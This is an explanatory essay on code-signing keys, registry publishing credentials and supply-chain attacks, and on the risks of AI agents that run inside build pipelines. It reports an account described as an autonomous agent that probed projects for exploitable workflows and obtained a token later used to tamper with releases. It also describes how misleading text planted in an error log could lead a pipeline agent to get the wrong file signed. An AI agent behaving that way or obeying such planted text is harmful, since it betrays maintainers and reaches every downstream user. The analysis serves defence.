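# Signing keys and release authority when AI agents work in build pipelines

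## Signing keys, release credentials and agents in a build pipeline

Software signing attaches a producer's identity to a program so that recipients can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to operating systems. Microsoft announced a scheme for Windows programs in 1996, and Linux distributions such as Debian built similar checks into their package tools. Phones, laptops and servers now routinely check signatures before they install an update. Few users look at the code, so anyone who can produce a valid signature, or publish under a trusted name, can reach every user of a program at once.

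A build pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns source code into a tested, signed and published product. For a long time those steps were fixed scripts. Developers now also run programs driven by language models in the pipeline, some of them close to the credentials used to sign or publish software, and it is not obvious which of the older safeguards still work.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

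A digital signature depends on two numbers, called keys, that the producer generates together. The private key, known as the signing key when it is used for software, creates signatures, and the public key verifies them. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, allows anyone to know the public key but requires the owner to keep the private key secret.

To sign a file m, a program computes a digest H(m), a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. It then combines the digest with the private key to get the signature, s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The recipient's computer recomputes the digest from the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns "valid" only if s was made from the matching private key and the same digest. With sound cryptography, deriving the private key from the public key is infeasible.

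According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance holds only while the owner controls the key, because the mathematics identifies a key rather than a person or company.

A public key is just a number, so the recipient needs some reason to connect it with a particular producer. A certification authority provides that reason by checking the producer's identity and issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to that producer. The recipient's computer checks the certificate with the authority's public key, and the chain of checks ends at a trust anchor, usually a public key stored on the device in advance.

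The layers make recovery possible. If a thief steals one producer's signing key, the authority can revoke that producer's certificate (withdraw it before it expires) without changing the trust anchor. But revocation protects only devices that check for it, and *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018) warns that limited revocation mechanisms in some systems make key theft worse. Many producers also obtain a time stamp from an independent authority, so that devices can keep accepting releases signed before the key expired or was stolen.

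### Holding the key, obtaining a signature, releasing

In a well-run organisation, developers may be able to ship software even though none of them has the signing key. Cooper and colleagues describe a code signing system, a service that keeps the signing keys, preferably in a hardware security module, which is a device that uses keys without releasing them. The service receives code, checks that the submitter is authorised and has any approvals the organisation's policy requires, and returns a signature. A developer with submission rights can therefore get a file signed without seeing the key. App stores take this further, since the store holds the key and outside developers only submit.

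The same paper lists theft of the private key and the signing of unauthorized code as separate threats. A thief with a copy of the key can sign anything, on any machine, until revocation takes effect. An intruder who can only submit code needs the signing service every time, and can no longer sign code once the service's operator withdraws permission. The recipient cannot tell the two cases apart, or tell either from an honest release. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, also says that misused signing material results in a valid signature.

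Release authority is the power to make a version of software available to its users, whether or not one holds the signing key. Signing a file does not distribute it, and someone who can publish but cannot sign may still reach every user whose installer does not require a signature.

### Registries, runners and credentials

Developers get most reusable software components from package registries, public servers from which tools download a component by name. PyPI, the Python registry, holds more than 670,000 packages. According to Kalu and Davis, npm, the JavaScript registry, serves tens of billions of downloads a week. Machines start a significant fraction of those downloads, so a bad version can enter other products before anyone has looked at it.

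Many projects build and publish through a hosted automation service such as GitHub Actions. In GitHub Actions, a workflow is an automated process that the project describes in a file alongside its source code. An event starts the workflow, such as a timer, a new piece of code, a newly opened issue (a public report or request), or a pull request (a proposal to change the code). The workflow's jobs run on a runner, a server that GitHub by default creates fresh for each run. Strangers can open issues and pull requests on a public project, so they can start some of its workflows.

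A fresh runner has no passwords, so the project stores secrets, such as tokens and keys, with the automation service. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes that secret, and a project can withhold some secrets until a named reviewer approves the job.

The publishing credential, a token or identity that a registry accepts as permission to publish, matters more than most secrets. The older kind is a long-lived token that works for anyone with a copy. Trusted publishing replaces it with a short-lived identity issued to a named workflow. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, describes the exchange in 2025 guidance for registries. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository (the project's store of source code) and which workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the automation service issues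 a signed token identifying the workflow. The registry verifies the token, compares it with the maintainer's entry, and returns a narrowly limited credential that soon expires. More than 13,000 projects on PyPI had voluntarily adopted trusted publishing by the time of this guidance.

### One package, from a proposed change to an installed update

Suppose a small open-source library called tidetable calculates high and low water for harbours. Marta and Joon maintain it, and a few thousand other programs depend on it. A stranger finds an error in how it handles leap years and proposes a correction.

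The first step is review, in which Marta reads the proposed change and merges it into the source code. Automated tests can block the merge under a rule that the maintainers set, but Marta judges whether the change is good. She judges the source text, which no user will install in that form.

Marta then marks the current source as version 2.4.1, which starts the release workflow. A runner fetches the source, downloads compilers and other components, and packs the result into one archive. Nobody makes decisions during the build because the workflow file fixes the steps, although the downloaded tools also affect the archive. The build service adds provenance, a signed record of which builder made the archive, from which source and with which settings.

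The release job sends the archive to the project's signing service to be signed with a key held in a hardware module. The service's only rule is that the request must come from tidetable's release job. Marta and Joon wrote that rule two years ago, and the service has used it to decide every request since. The service cannot check whether the code in the archive calculates tides correctly.

At publication, the job exchanges its workflow identity for a short-lived credential and uploads the archive. Because tidetable uses staged publishing, the upload goes to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it before users can install it. npm's *Staged publishing* requires a second login factor for approval but not for uploading to the queue. Joon approves version 2.4.1 with his phone, so he holds release authority. Under direct publishing, an upload makes the version available immediately, as GitHub's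 *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains. The release job would then hold release authority, and no person would decide at this step. Both arrangements are in use, though GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends staging only and lets maintainers opt in to direct publishing.

The last step is installation. A ferry company's build server downloads the newest release in the 2.4 series, which is 2.4.1, checks the signature against tidetable's public key, and installs it. An engineer at the company decided months earlier to accept any release in that series, so nobody there decides whether to install this one.

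### How far the signature carries

The ferry company may never contact the registry. Many firms download through their own cache or from a mirror that copies the registry. Kalu and Davis base their case for signing on these intermediaries. They count two parties when producer and user deal directly, three with a registry between them, and four with a mirror or cache as well. Each added party creates a trust boundary, a point at which the recipient has to trust that someone else passed the software on unaltered. A registry can demand strong logins and keep audit logs, but those protections don't cover the file after it leaves the registry. A signature stays with the file, and an installer can check it even on a network with no outside connection.

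The paper argues against the view that registries have become secure enough to make signing a poor use of effort. It accepts that signing can be redundant for a download straight from a well-defended registry. It replies that a bare checksum does not identify the publisher, and that registries fail. Intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and a bug found there in 2016 could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages. The paper does not measure how many attacks signatures would have stopped, but its central claim doesn't need such a number, since a login check at the registry cannot protect a copy that someone alters later on a mirror.

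Kalu and Davis then add a boundary between an AI system and the people who use its output. They worry that a coding assistant might suggest or fetch a malicious component, such as one whose name imitates a popular package. Their example, a fake Solana library on PyPI in 2022 designed to steal cryptocurrency keys, did not involve AI. Signatures let the assistant check a component automatically before including it, and let people audit the choice afterwards.

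That argument is sound for an agent that receives packages, but an agent in tidetable's own pipeline works on the code before it is signed. If the agent alters the code, the altered archive gets tidetable's valid signature, and the copy on every mirror and cache passes the check.

### What a pipeline agent does

A pipeline agent is a program driven by a language model that chooses its own actions inside a build pipeline and can use credentials there. Conventional workflows consist of what GitHub calls deterministic steps, and agentic workflows add an agent that interprets instructions in ordinary language and calls tools. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the company's own system, a developer writes one file with a header that sets when the agent runs, what it may access and which outputs it may produce, and a body that describes the job in prose. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*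 (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,248 of these files and found that the body had a median length of 556.5 words. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) notes that such workflows run on schedules or repository events, without a person starting each run. No one writes out the full list of commands in advance either, because the model picks many of its commands during the run, after reading the issue, error log or code in front of it.

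Most of the work agents do in build pipelines is modest. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) found coding-agent workflows in the histories of 6,345 GitHub repositories and inferred the tasks of 9,265 current workflows. Of these, 38.4% reviewed changes, 34.4% sorted incoming issues, and only 5.7% wrote code to carry out a request.

Khelifi and colleagues describe three agents used to maintain builds in the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every twelve hours, the first investigates failed builds and tests, then files issues about them. The second reads those issues and either attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests or asks the responsible people for help. The third assesses the other two each day and proposes edits to their instructions for humans to review.

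Agents also prepare releases. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that reads the changes since the last release, chooses the next version number and updates the list of changes. Maintainers had merged 22 of its 28 proposals. The choice of version number can affect who receives a release automatically. The ferry company accepts anything in tidetable's 2.4 series, so it would automatically receive a change that an agent labels 2.4.2 instead of 3.0.0.

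GitHub advises keeping builds, tests and deployments deterministic and using agents for tasks that need interpretation. In its own system, agents have read-only access by default, and GitHub says that a human must approve every pull request. It also warns that running a coding agent directly inside an ordinary workflow often grants more permission than the task requires. Many projects still do this. In the third quarter of 2026, only 26.6% of the new agent workflows that Ogenrwot and colleagues detected used GitHub's system. Standards bodies are already considering agents with more power. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, gives deploying code to production as an example of an agent's work.

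### From a valid signature to the producer's intention

When the ferry company installs version 2.4.1, it infers from the valid signature that the producer meant to ship the release. The signature check establishes only that tidetable's key signed exactly these bytes, so the inference depends on six further premises.

1. Only the owner can make the key sign. This covers more than theft, since an outsider who can get the signing service to accept a file has no need of the key.
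2. Only the release job uses the publishing credential. Otherwise a version could appear under tidetable's name without passing through the project's release process at all.
3. The build faithfully turned the recorded source into the product. Marta reviewed source text and the company installs an archive, so her review is worth something to the company only if the one really came from the other.
4. Someone would notice a false release in time. The company takes some comfort from having heard no alarm, which is reasonable only if a false release would raise one before most users had installed it.
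5. Independent people approved this exact release. Approval of an earlier draft doesn't count, and two approvals from accounts that one person controls amount to one.
6. The software running the pipeline carries out only its operator's instructions. With a fixed script, Marta and Joon can read those instructions in the workflow file. With an agent, the file contains the task, and the model works out the actions from the task and from whatever else it reads during the run.

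## Stolen keys and misused keys

The first premise, that only the owner can use the key to sign, fails if an intruder copies the key or gets the owner's system to sign the wrong file. The controls that followed the well-known thefts deal mostly with copying.

### Stuxnet, Bit9 and Storm-0558

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010, installed drivers validly signed with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. The signatures made the drivers look like ordinary products of known firms. SignPath's *Media Coverage*, a history of such attacks by a company that sells signing services, credits the signatures with letting the worm run and spread. That slightly overstates their role, since Stuxnet also exploited several unpatched flaws in Windows. The certification authority revoked both certificates in the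 summer of 2010. The two companies had offices in the same science park, which prompted speculation about a physical break-in, but no public account has established how the attackers obtained the keys.

It is known how intruders stole a signing key from Bit9, a security company whose product let a computer run only approved programs. According to SignPath, they got in through a public-facing web server in 2012. In 2013 Bit9 switched back on an archived virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that it had once used for signing, and the intruders took the private key for an old certificate from it. Bit9 had not installed its own product on the machine. The intruders signed malware with the key and used it against Bit9's customers in the defence industry, who had good reason to let their computers accept anything Bit9 had signed.

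Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that it links to China. In 2023 the group was found to be using a stolen Microsoft key that signed login tokens rather than software. A login token is a signed statement that its holder has proved who they are, and with the key the group could forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that tokens signed with it also opened the mailboxes of businesses and governments. The group got into mail at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

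In September 2023, Microsoft said that after a system crashed in 2021, a copy of its memory containing the key had ended up on a network that the group later entered. Six months later, Microsoft corrected this account because it had not found a copy that contained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

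Only the Bit9 incident, then, has a public explanation. Copying a key doesn't change it, so the owner often doesn't learn of the copy until someone uses it.

### When the owner's system signs the wrong thing

Other intruders have not needed to steal the key. In 2017 a group broke into the maker of CCleaner, a popular Windows utility, and added a backdoor to the program. The company's regular process then signed and distributed the altered version. According to SignPath, it reached more than two million users, and the attackers selected about 40 computers at technology and telecommunications firms for further infection.

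In another case from SignPath's history, attackers got the maker of a PDF editor to sign malicious code without breaking into its signing system. They set up an altered copy of a download site, and the company fetched a malicious component from it. The component was unsigned, but the company didn't check for a signature before packing it into its own product and signing the whole package.

### What hardware stops

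A hardware security module generates the key pair internally, takes in digests and returns signatures. If the device works as designed, an intruder who controls every other computer in the company still can't extract the private key from it.

The CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and software makers agree on certificate rules, has required such hardware since 1 June 2023 for code-signing certificates from public authorities. Before that, only the more expensive "extended validation" certificates required it, and producers with other certificates could keep the key in an ordinary file. The rule matters mainly for Windows software, because Apple issues its own certificates to Mac developers and Android developers generally create their own keys. Microsoft later moved its login-token keys into hardware modules too.

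The module cannot judge what it is signing. With the common SHA-256 function, a digest is 32 bytes long, and nothing in those bytes shows whether the program is harmless or malicious. Whatever system is allowed to send digests to the module must therefore decide what should be signed before sending them. SignPath argues that hardware would have prevented the theft of Bit9's key, but that the intruders could still have signed malware from the server they had taken over. SignPath has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is correct.

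Many build pipelines now store a credential for a network signing service instead of a signing key, because the key is kept in hardware and a producer cannot plug a physical device into a runner that GitHub creates fresh for each job. The producer can cancel a stolen credential without replacing the certificate, and the service can keep a record of each request. But any files an intruder has already had signed remain valid.

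### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

Shorter certificate lives limit how long a thief can keep signing with a stolen key. In March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum life of a code-signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days. But timestamps keep old releases valid after the certificate expires, and they do the same for malware that a thief signs and timestamps before the expiry date.

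Revocation is supposed to deal with this. On Windows, the certification authority can set a date t_r from which it no longer vouches for the key, and a device that checks will accept a timestamped file only if its signing time t_s is earlier than t_r. To block all the malware, the authority must set t_r no later than t_0, the time the thief first used the key. But that also blocks every honest release signed between t_r and the day the theft was discovered. A later t_r spares some of those releases but lets some malware through. The owner may not know t_0, so anyone in the position of Realtek or Microsoft would have had to guess it.

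The damage is greater when the certificate is higher in the chain. Certification authorities usually sign customers' certificates with an intermediate certificate, which sits between the root (the trust anchor) and the customer's certificate. DigiCert, a large certification authority, planned to revoke several of its intermediates in May 2026 as part of a reorganisation. It told customers that their own certificates would stay active, but that software would treat them as invalid once the intermediate above them was revoked.

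### OpenAI's two rotations

OpenAI announced in April 2026, and again in May, that it had to rotate the certificate it uses to sign its Mac applications, which means replacing the certificate and retiring the old one. Together, the two cases show most of what makes revocation awkward.

The first began with Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests that is downloaded over 100 million times a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account in late March and published two malicious packages. It says security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers. The packages stayed online for three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

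That was long enough to affect OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 31 March the GitHub Actions workflow that signed the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. "Certificate" here must include the private key, because a certificate alone is public and cannot sign anything. The workflow also had access to OpenAI's material for notarization, a separate step in which a developer submits an app to Apple for a malware scan. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that have not been notarized.

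OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably failed to copy the certificate. It cited when the code ran, how the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps, and other mitigating factors that it did not list. If so, the certificate was protected partly by luck in how the steps were ordered. OpenAI still treated it as compromised. It hired an outside forensics firm, reviewed every notarization made with the old signing material, found only ones it had expected, and confirmed that nobody had altered its published software. It found no malware signed in its name and no evidence that anyone had accessed user data.

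The root cause, in OpenAI's account, was a misconfigured workflow, and it named two faults:

- The workflow referred to a reusable component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version.
- The workflow had no minimum release age for new packages. This setting makes the download tool ignore any version published too recently.

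The malicious packages were online for only three hours, so a minimum package age of one day would have kept them out. The mistake was so serious because one workflow both ran freshly downloaded outside code and had access to the signing certificate, an arrangement that OpenAI's explanation does not list as a fault.

OpenAI published its findings on 10 April but scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May. It had already arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under that certificate. A fake OpenAI app signed with a stolen key would therefore lack notarization, and macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. Revoking the certificate immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine apps. The company gave users what it called a 30-day window to update and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

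I think that was a reasonable tradeoff, though it depended on Apple having a second check that OpenAI could shut off separately. If users' devices checked only the signature, a producer would have had to choose between letting a possible thief keep using the key and breaking its own software.

Some users still lost the app. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user describes waking a Mac to find Codex in the bin and suspects a feud between Apple and OpenAI. An Apple support engineer declined to speak for another developer and linked to OpenAI's Axios notice.

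On 13 May, five days after the revocation date, OpenAI announced that it would have to replace the new certificate as well. Malware from the compromise of TanStack, another set of JavaScript libraries, had reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal source code repositories those employees could reach and copied "limited credential material" from them. Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products. The company says that its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were "impacted", but does not say whether the attackers copied them. It found no misuse of the credentials, no malware signed with its certificates and no changes to its published software.

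The cause this time was partly timing. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum release age, software to check where new packages came from, and stronger protection for the credentials in its pipeline, but the two devices had not yet received the settings that would have prevented the download. OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy code. It set revocation for 12 June, for the same reasons as before. Only Mac users had to take action, for the second time in about two months.

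The Windows key is puzzling because, under the 2023 rule, a Windows signing key certified by a public authority should be kept in hardware and so could not be stored in a repository. The repositories may have held a credential for using the key, or a key outside the rule's scope. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which was the case, but replacing everything was the safe response either way.

### Keys that outsiders can compute

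In October 2026, it emerged that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, could be obtained without theft. The keys belonged to intermediate certificates, so anyone who had them could issue certificates in other people's names. Six of the intermediates were for websites and two were for code signing, according to *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026), which reports an advisory from India's cybersecurity agency.

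Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) attributes the compromise to keys generated with too little randomness. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number, about 116 digits long. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) reports that three of the keys were 4, 56 and 115. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, explains that all eight were below 256, so anyone could try every possible key against the public certificate. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second, and an AI agent later repeated the work from a single prompt.

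The keys came from a formal ceremony on 30 April 2025 that used a hardware security module. According to the company's preliminary account, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), the module first created sound keys. eMudhra planned to move these keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, so the staff rehearsed an export with a script that encrypted each key, decrypted it and loaded it back into the module. This left two objects with the same label for each authority. The staff assumed that both held the same key, but the reloaded ones held the weak numbers, and eMudhra issued its certificates for those. Keeping these keys in the module did not make them secure, because the keys themselves were weak. At the start of November, it was still unclear why the script had produced the weak numbers.

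*Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the error lasted 18 months and that two independent audits missed it. It ended on 17 October, when a researcher proved they held all eight keys by signing a short message with each. Mozilla blocked the certificates in Firefox less than three hours after receiving the report, according to *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (Jackson). Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra says it revoked them within 14 hours.

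Whether anyone exploited the keys in those 18 months is unknown. India's agency had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and eMudhra says that none of the eight intermediates had issued certificates to customers. That is slightly at odds with the preliminary account Hochstein quotes, in which one of the issuers had gone into production. The commercial damage is clearer. eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported that eight more of eMudhra's authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust.

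Revoking the certificates did not protect every program, because many never check for revocation. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site that Jackson also published, lists programming languages and Linux distributions that needed a software update before they would reject the certificates. Some programs cannot block a single intermediate, so Mozilla removed the root above the compromised intermediates from its shared list. It warned that those programs would be unable to reach some honest servers until the servers changed certificates. On 7 November Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, noted a report that GitHub's public macOS runners, which run build pipelines, still accepted certificates from the compromised intermediates. Without an update, such a system could keep trusting the intermediates until they expire in April 2040.

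Old RSA private keys are also becoming possible to compute, though this takes far more computation. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and whoever factors that product can compute the private key, wherever the owner keeps it. NIST stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new US government signatures after 2013, and in 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number. New code-signing certificates are out of range because the industry has required RSA keys of at least 3072 bits since 2021. Old devices that still check updates against a built-in 1024-bit key are at risk. Their makers need to replace that key before anyone else can compute the private key and sign updates.

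### An agent that may ask for signatures

Tidetable, the small library that calculates tides, keeps its signing key secure in a hardware module. Its signing service signs any file the release job submits, with no other checks. Suppose Marta and Joon add an agent to that job to repair failed builds. The agent cannot copy the key, but it can get any file signed by submitting it. If it submits the wrong file, through its own error or because someone planted misleading text in an error log, the service will still give that file a valid tidetable signature.

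The usual response to a stolen key would help little here. OpenAI could look for misuse by searching for notarizations it had not expected, but the agent's request would look normal in Marta and Joon's records because it came from the right job at release time. Revoking the certificate would disable their legitimate releases along with the bad one. They could then create a new key, stored in better hardware and with a shorter-lived certificate, but the agent could use it as soon as they connected it to the release job.

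## Publishing credentials and their replacement by short-lived identities

An intruder with a stolen registry token may be able to reach tidetable's users without getting its signing service to sign anything, because the usual install tools for Python and JavaScript don't check a maintainer's own signature by default. In 2023, PyPI stopped supporting maintainers' signatures made with PGP, an older signing system. npm signs the packages it serves with its own key, so a file uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a legitimate release. The registry lists the file under the maintainer's name, and every program that accepts new versions automatically will install it.

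A token is weaker than a signing key in that it works only through the registry, which can cancel the token and withdraw a bad version published with it. But withdrawing a version doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

### Two thefts of stored tokens

In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a workflow component that lists the files a proposed change touches. More than 23,000 repositories used it, many by a movable version tag, a fault OpenAI later found in its own signing workflow. The altered component copied secrets from the runner's memory into the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories whose logs had exposed secrets. Most of these secrets were GitHub tokens that expired when the job ended, but some were longer-lived credentials for npm, Docker Hub and Amazon's cloud.

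Short-lived credentials had already protected many of the victims, but the attack began with a long-lived token. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks traced it to a personal access token from SpotBugs, a tool for checking Java code. The attackers had stolen the token about three months before they used it.

The first Shai-Hulud worm, in September 2025, searched for credentials on each machine that installed an infected package. If it found an npm token, it automatically published infected versions of other packages that the token's owner maintained. It also posted stolen secrets in public repositories. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, the attackers compromised 195 packages and published more than 500 malicious versions through dozens of maintainers' accounts.

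GitHub, which owns npm, responded by shortening the life of tokens. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set a default of seven days and a maximum of 90 for new tokens that can publish; previously there was no maximum. According to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), the company cancelled every older "classic" token in December 2025, and logging in now gives a developer a two-hour session. These limits would have helped against the SpotBugs thief, who waited for months, but they do much less against a worm, which can use a token within minutes of finding it.

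### How trusted publishing works

For tidetable, the trusted publishing exchange goes like this in detail:

1. Marta writes a rule at the registry. For a project on GitHub, npm's *Trusted publishers* requires the owner's name, the repository's name and the file name of the workflow. She can add an environment, a GitHub setting that can hold a job until a reviewer approves it.
2. When the release job is ready to upload, it asks GitHub for a statement of identity. GitHub answers only if the workflow file gives the job permission to ask. The statement lists the repository, the workflow, the event that started the run and the registry that should receive it, and GitHub signs it.
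3. The job sends the statement to the registry. The registry checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, then compares the statement with Marta's rule. Every field in the rule has to match.
4. The registry returns a publishing credential. On PyPI, as Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains, this covers only the projects whose rules match the statement. It expires after 15 minutes.
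5. The job uploads the archive with that credential.

Between releases there is no publishing secret to steal. Marta doesn't have to paste a credential into a settings page or remember to revoke it when a maintainer leaves. If a credential does end up in a log, it will probably have expired before anyone reads it.

All this assumes that only the intended workflow step can request the statement. According to npm's documentation, the credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". That is fair when a thief searches the project's stored secrets, but too strong when an attacker's code runs inside the release job. Such code doesn't need to extract anything, because it can request a statement from GitHub just as the upload step does. npm's own sample workflow for GitHub installs the dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and uploads the result in a single job that has permission to request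 the statement, so any dependency whose code runs during the tests has that permission too. A maintainer can avoid this by building in one job and publishing in another that only receives and uploads the finished archive.

An agent that repairs builds in tidetable's release job is in the same position as those dependencies. Marta and Joon could have limited a stored token to the upload step, although the tj-actions compromise showed that steps on one runner are barely isolated from each other. GitHub gives a whole job permission to request an identity, so the agent would have that permission from the moment the job started.

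The rule also names a workflow file but doesn't restrict its contents. Someone who can edit that file in tidetable's repository can change what the job publishes, and the identity presented to the registry will still match the rule.

### A rule tied to a name

Some of npm's rules could match the wrong repository, a problem that became public in October 2026. The company Bloom Security found the flaw and reported it on 6 June. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm stored the repository's address (the owner's name and the repository's name) and used the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each repository only after the first successful release under the rule. If a maintainer set up a rule, never published with it, and later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger who registered the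 abandoned address could inherit the right to publish.

The stranger needed no stolen credential. GitHub's statement was genuine and had contained the permanent number all along, but npm didn't compare it.

Adebayo (2026) estimates in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the exposed packages had more than 10 million downloads in total. These figures measure exposure, so they don't show that anyone hijacked a package. GitHub shipped its fix on 2 October, almost four months after the flaw was reported.

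A new rule now expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. This removes the many forgotten rules, but a new rule still depends on a name until that first release, which can be up to two days. Projects that use CircleCI, another automation service, enter the permanent identifiers on npm's form from the start.

At the same time, GitHub changed npm to reject identity statements from workflow runs triggered by a comment on an issue or pull request. npm already rejected them from one kind of run triggered by a pull request. The change narrows the group of outsiders who can cause a workflow to request publishing access.

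### Tokens that outlive the change

After a maintainer sets up trusted publishing for a package, npm still accepts tokens, the older method, until a maintainer selects a separate setting that disallows them. npm's documentation strongly recommends selecting it.

Some maintainers had practical reasons to keep a long-lived token. Until September 2026 a package could have only one trusted publishing rule, and GitHub acknowledges that maintainers with several release workflows sometimes kept a token for the others. Until the end of that month, trusted publishing also couldn't manage dist-tags, the labels such as "latest" that tell an installer which version to fetch when the user doesn't specify one. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) says that projects that had otherwise given up tokens had to keep one only to manage these tags.

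Moving a tag is a form of release authority, because whoever can point "latest" at an old version with a known flaw can send that flaw to new users without publishing anything. Stage-only tokens, which npm introduced to give staged publishing to workflows that can't yet use trusted publishing, carry the same risk. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still move tags and mark versions as deprecated. In January 2027, npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass the second login factor.

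The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends a slower, manual process instead of automated publishing for security-critical libraries with a small, trusted group of maintainers. This takes release authority out of the pipeline, but the maintainers must then handle credentials carefully on their own machines.

### Trivy and the credentials that survived

Trivy is a tool that scans software for known flaws, and many projects run it in their build pipelines. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began opening pull requests at several large public projects, looking for workflows that would run a stranger's code with access to the project's secrets. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. It is not publicly known how much a person directed it. At Trivy, the account obtained a personal access token,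 and the intruder used it to delete releases and publish a tampered version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials at the start of March, but on 19 March attackers published a malicious release of Trivy and redirected nearly all the version tags of its GitHub component to code that stole secrets. Aqua said this happened because it had not replaced all the credentials at once. The attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to read the new ones. Aqua did not identify the old credential with certainty.

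One of the victims was LiteLLM, a Python tool that lets programs call more than a hundred language models. Companies that run it as a central gateway typically store the keys to all their model accounts there, which makes it an attractive target. LiteLLM's *Security Update* linked the attack to credentials stolen through Trivy. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a group known as TeamPCP used a stolen PyPI token on 24 March to publish two malicious versions 13 minutes apart. Researchers at another company noticed the malware about an hour later because a bug in it crashed their system.

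The attack on LiteLLM is the clearest failure of the second premise. LiteLLM found that nobody had added malicious code to its main source code. The attackers needed only the token to publish, so they skipped the source, the review and the release process.

### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline, with a separate repository for releases. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that the new pipeline also used PyPI's trusted publishing. Seven months after the rebuild, an attacker published a malicious version 1.107.0 through the new pipeline.

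*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the attack. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system that ran coding agents and let them propose changes on GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and the account doesn't explain why.

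The key worked for another four and a half months. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and took the GitHub token with which the agents opened their pull requests. The agents only needed to propose changes in some repositories, but the token gave them full control of every repository in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, because it belonged to the organisation's owner and nobody had limited its permissions. It also came from a login that had already passed the second factor, so GitHub didn't ask for that factor again before sensitive actions.

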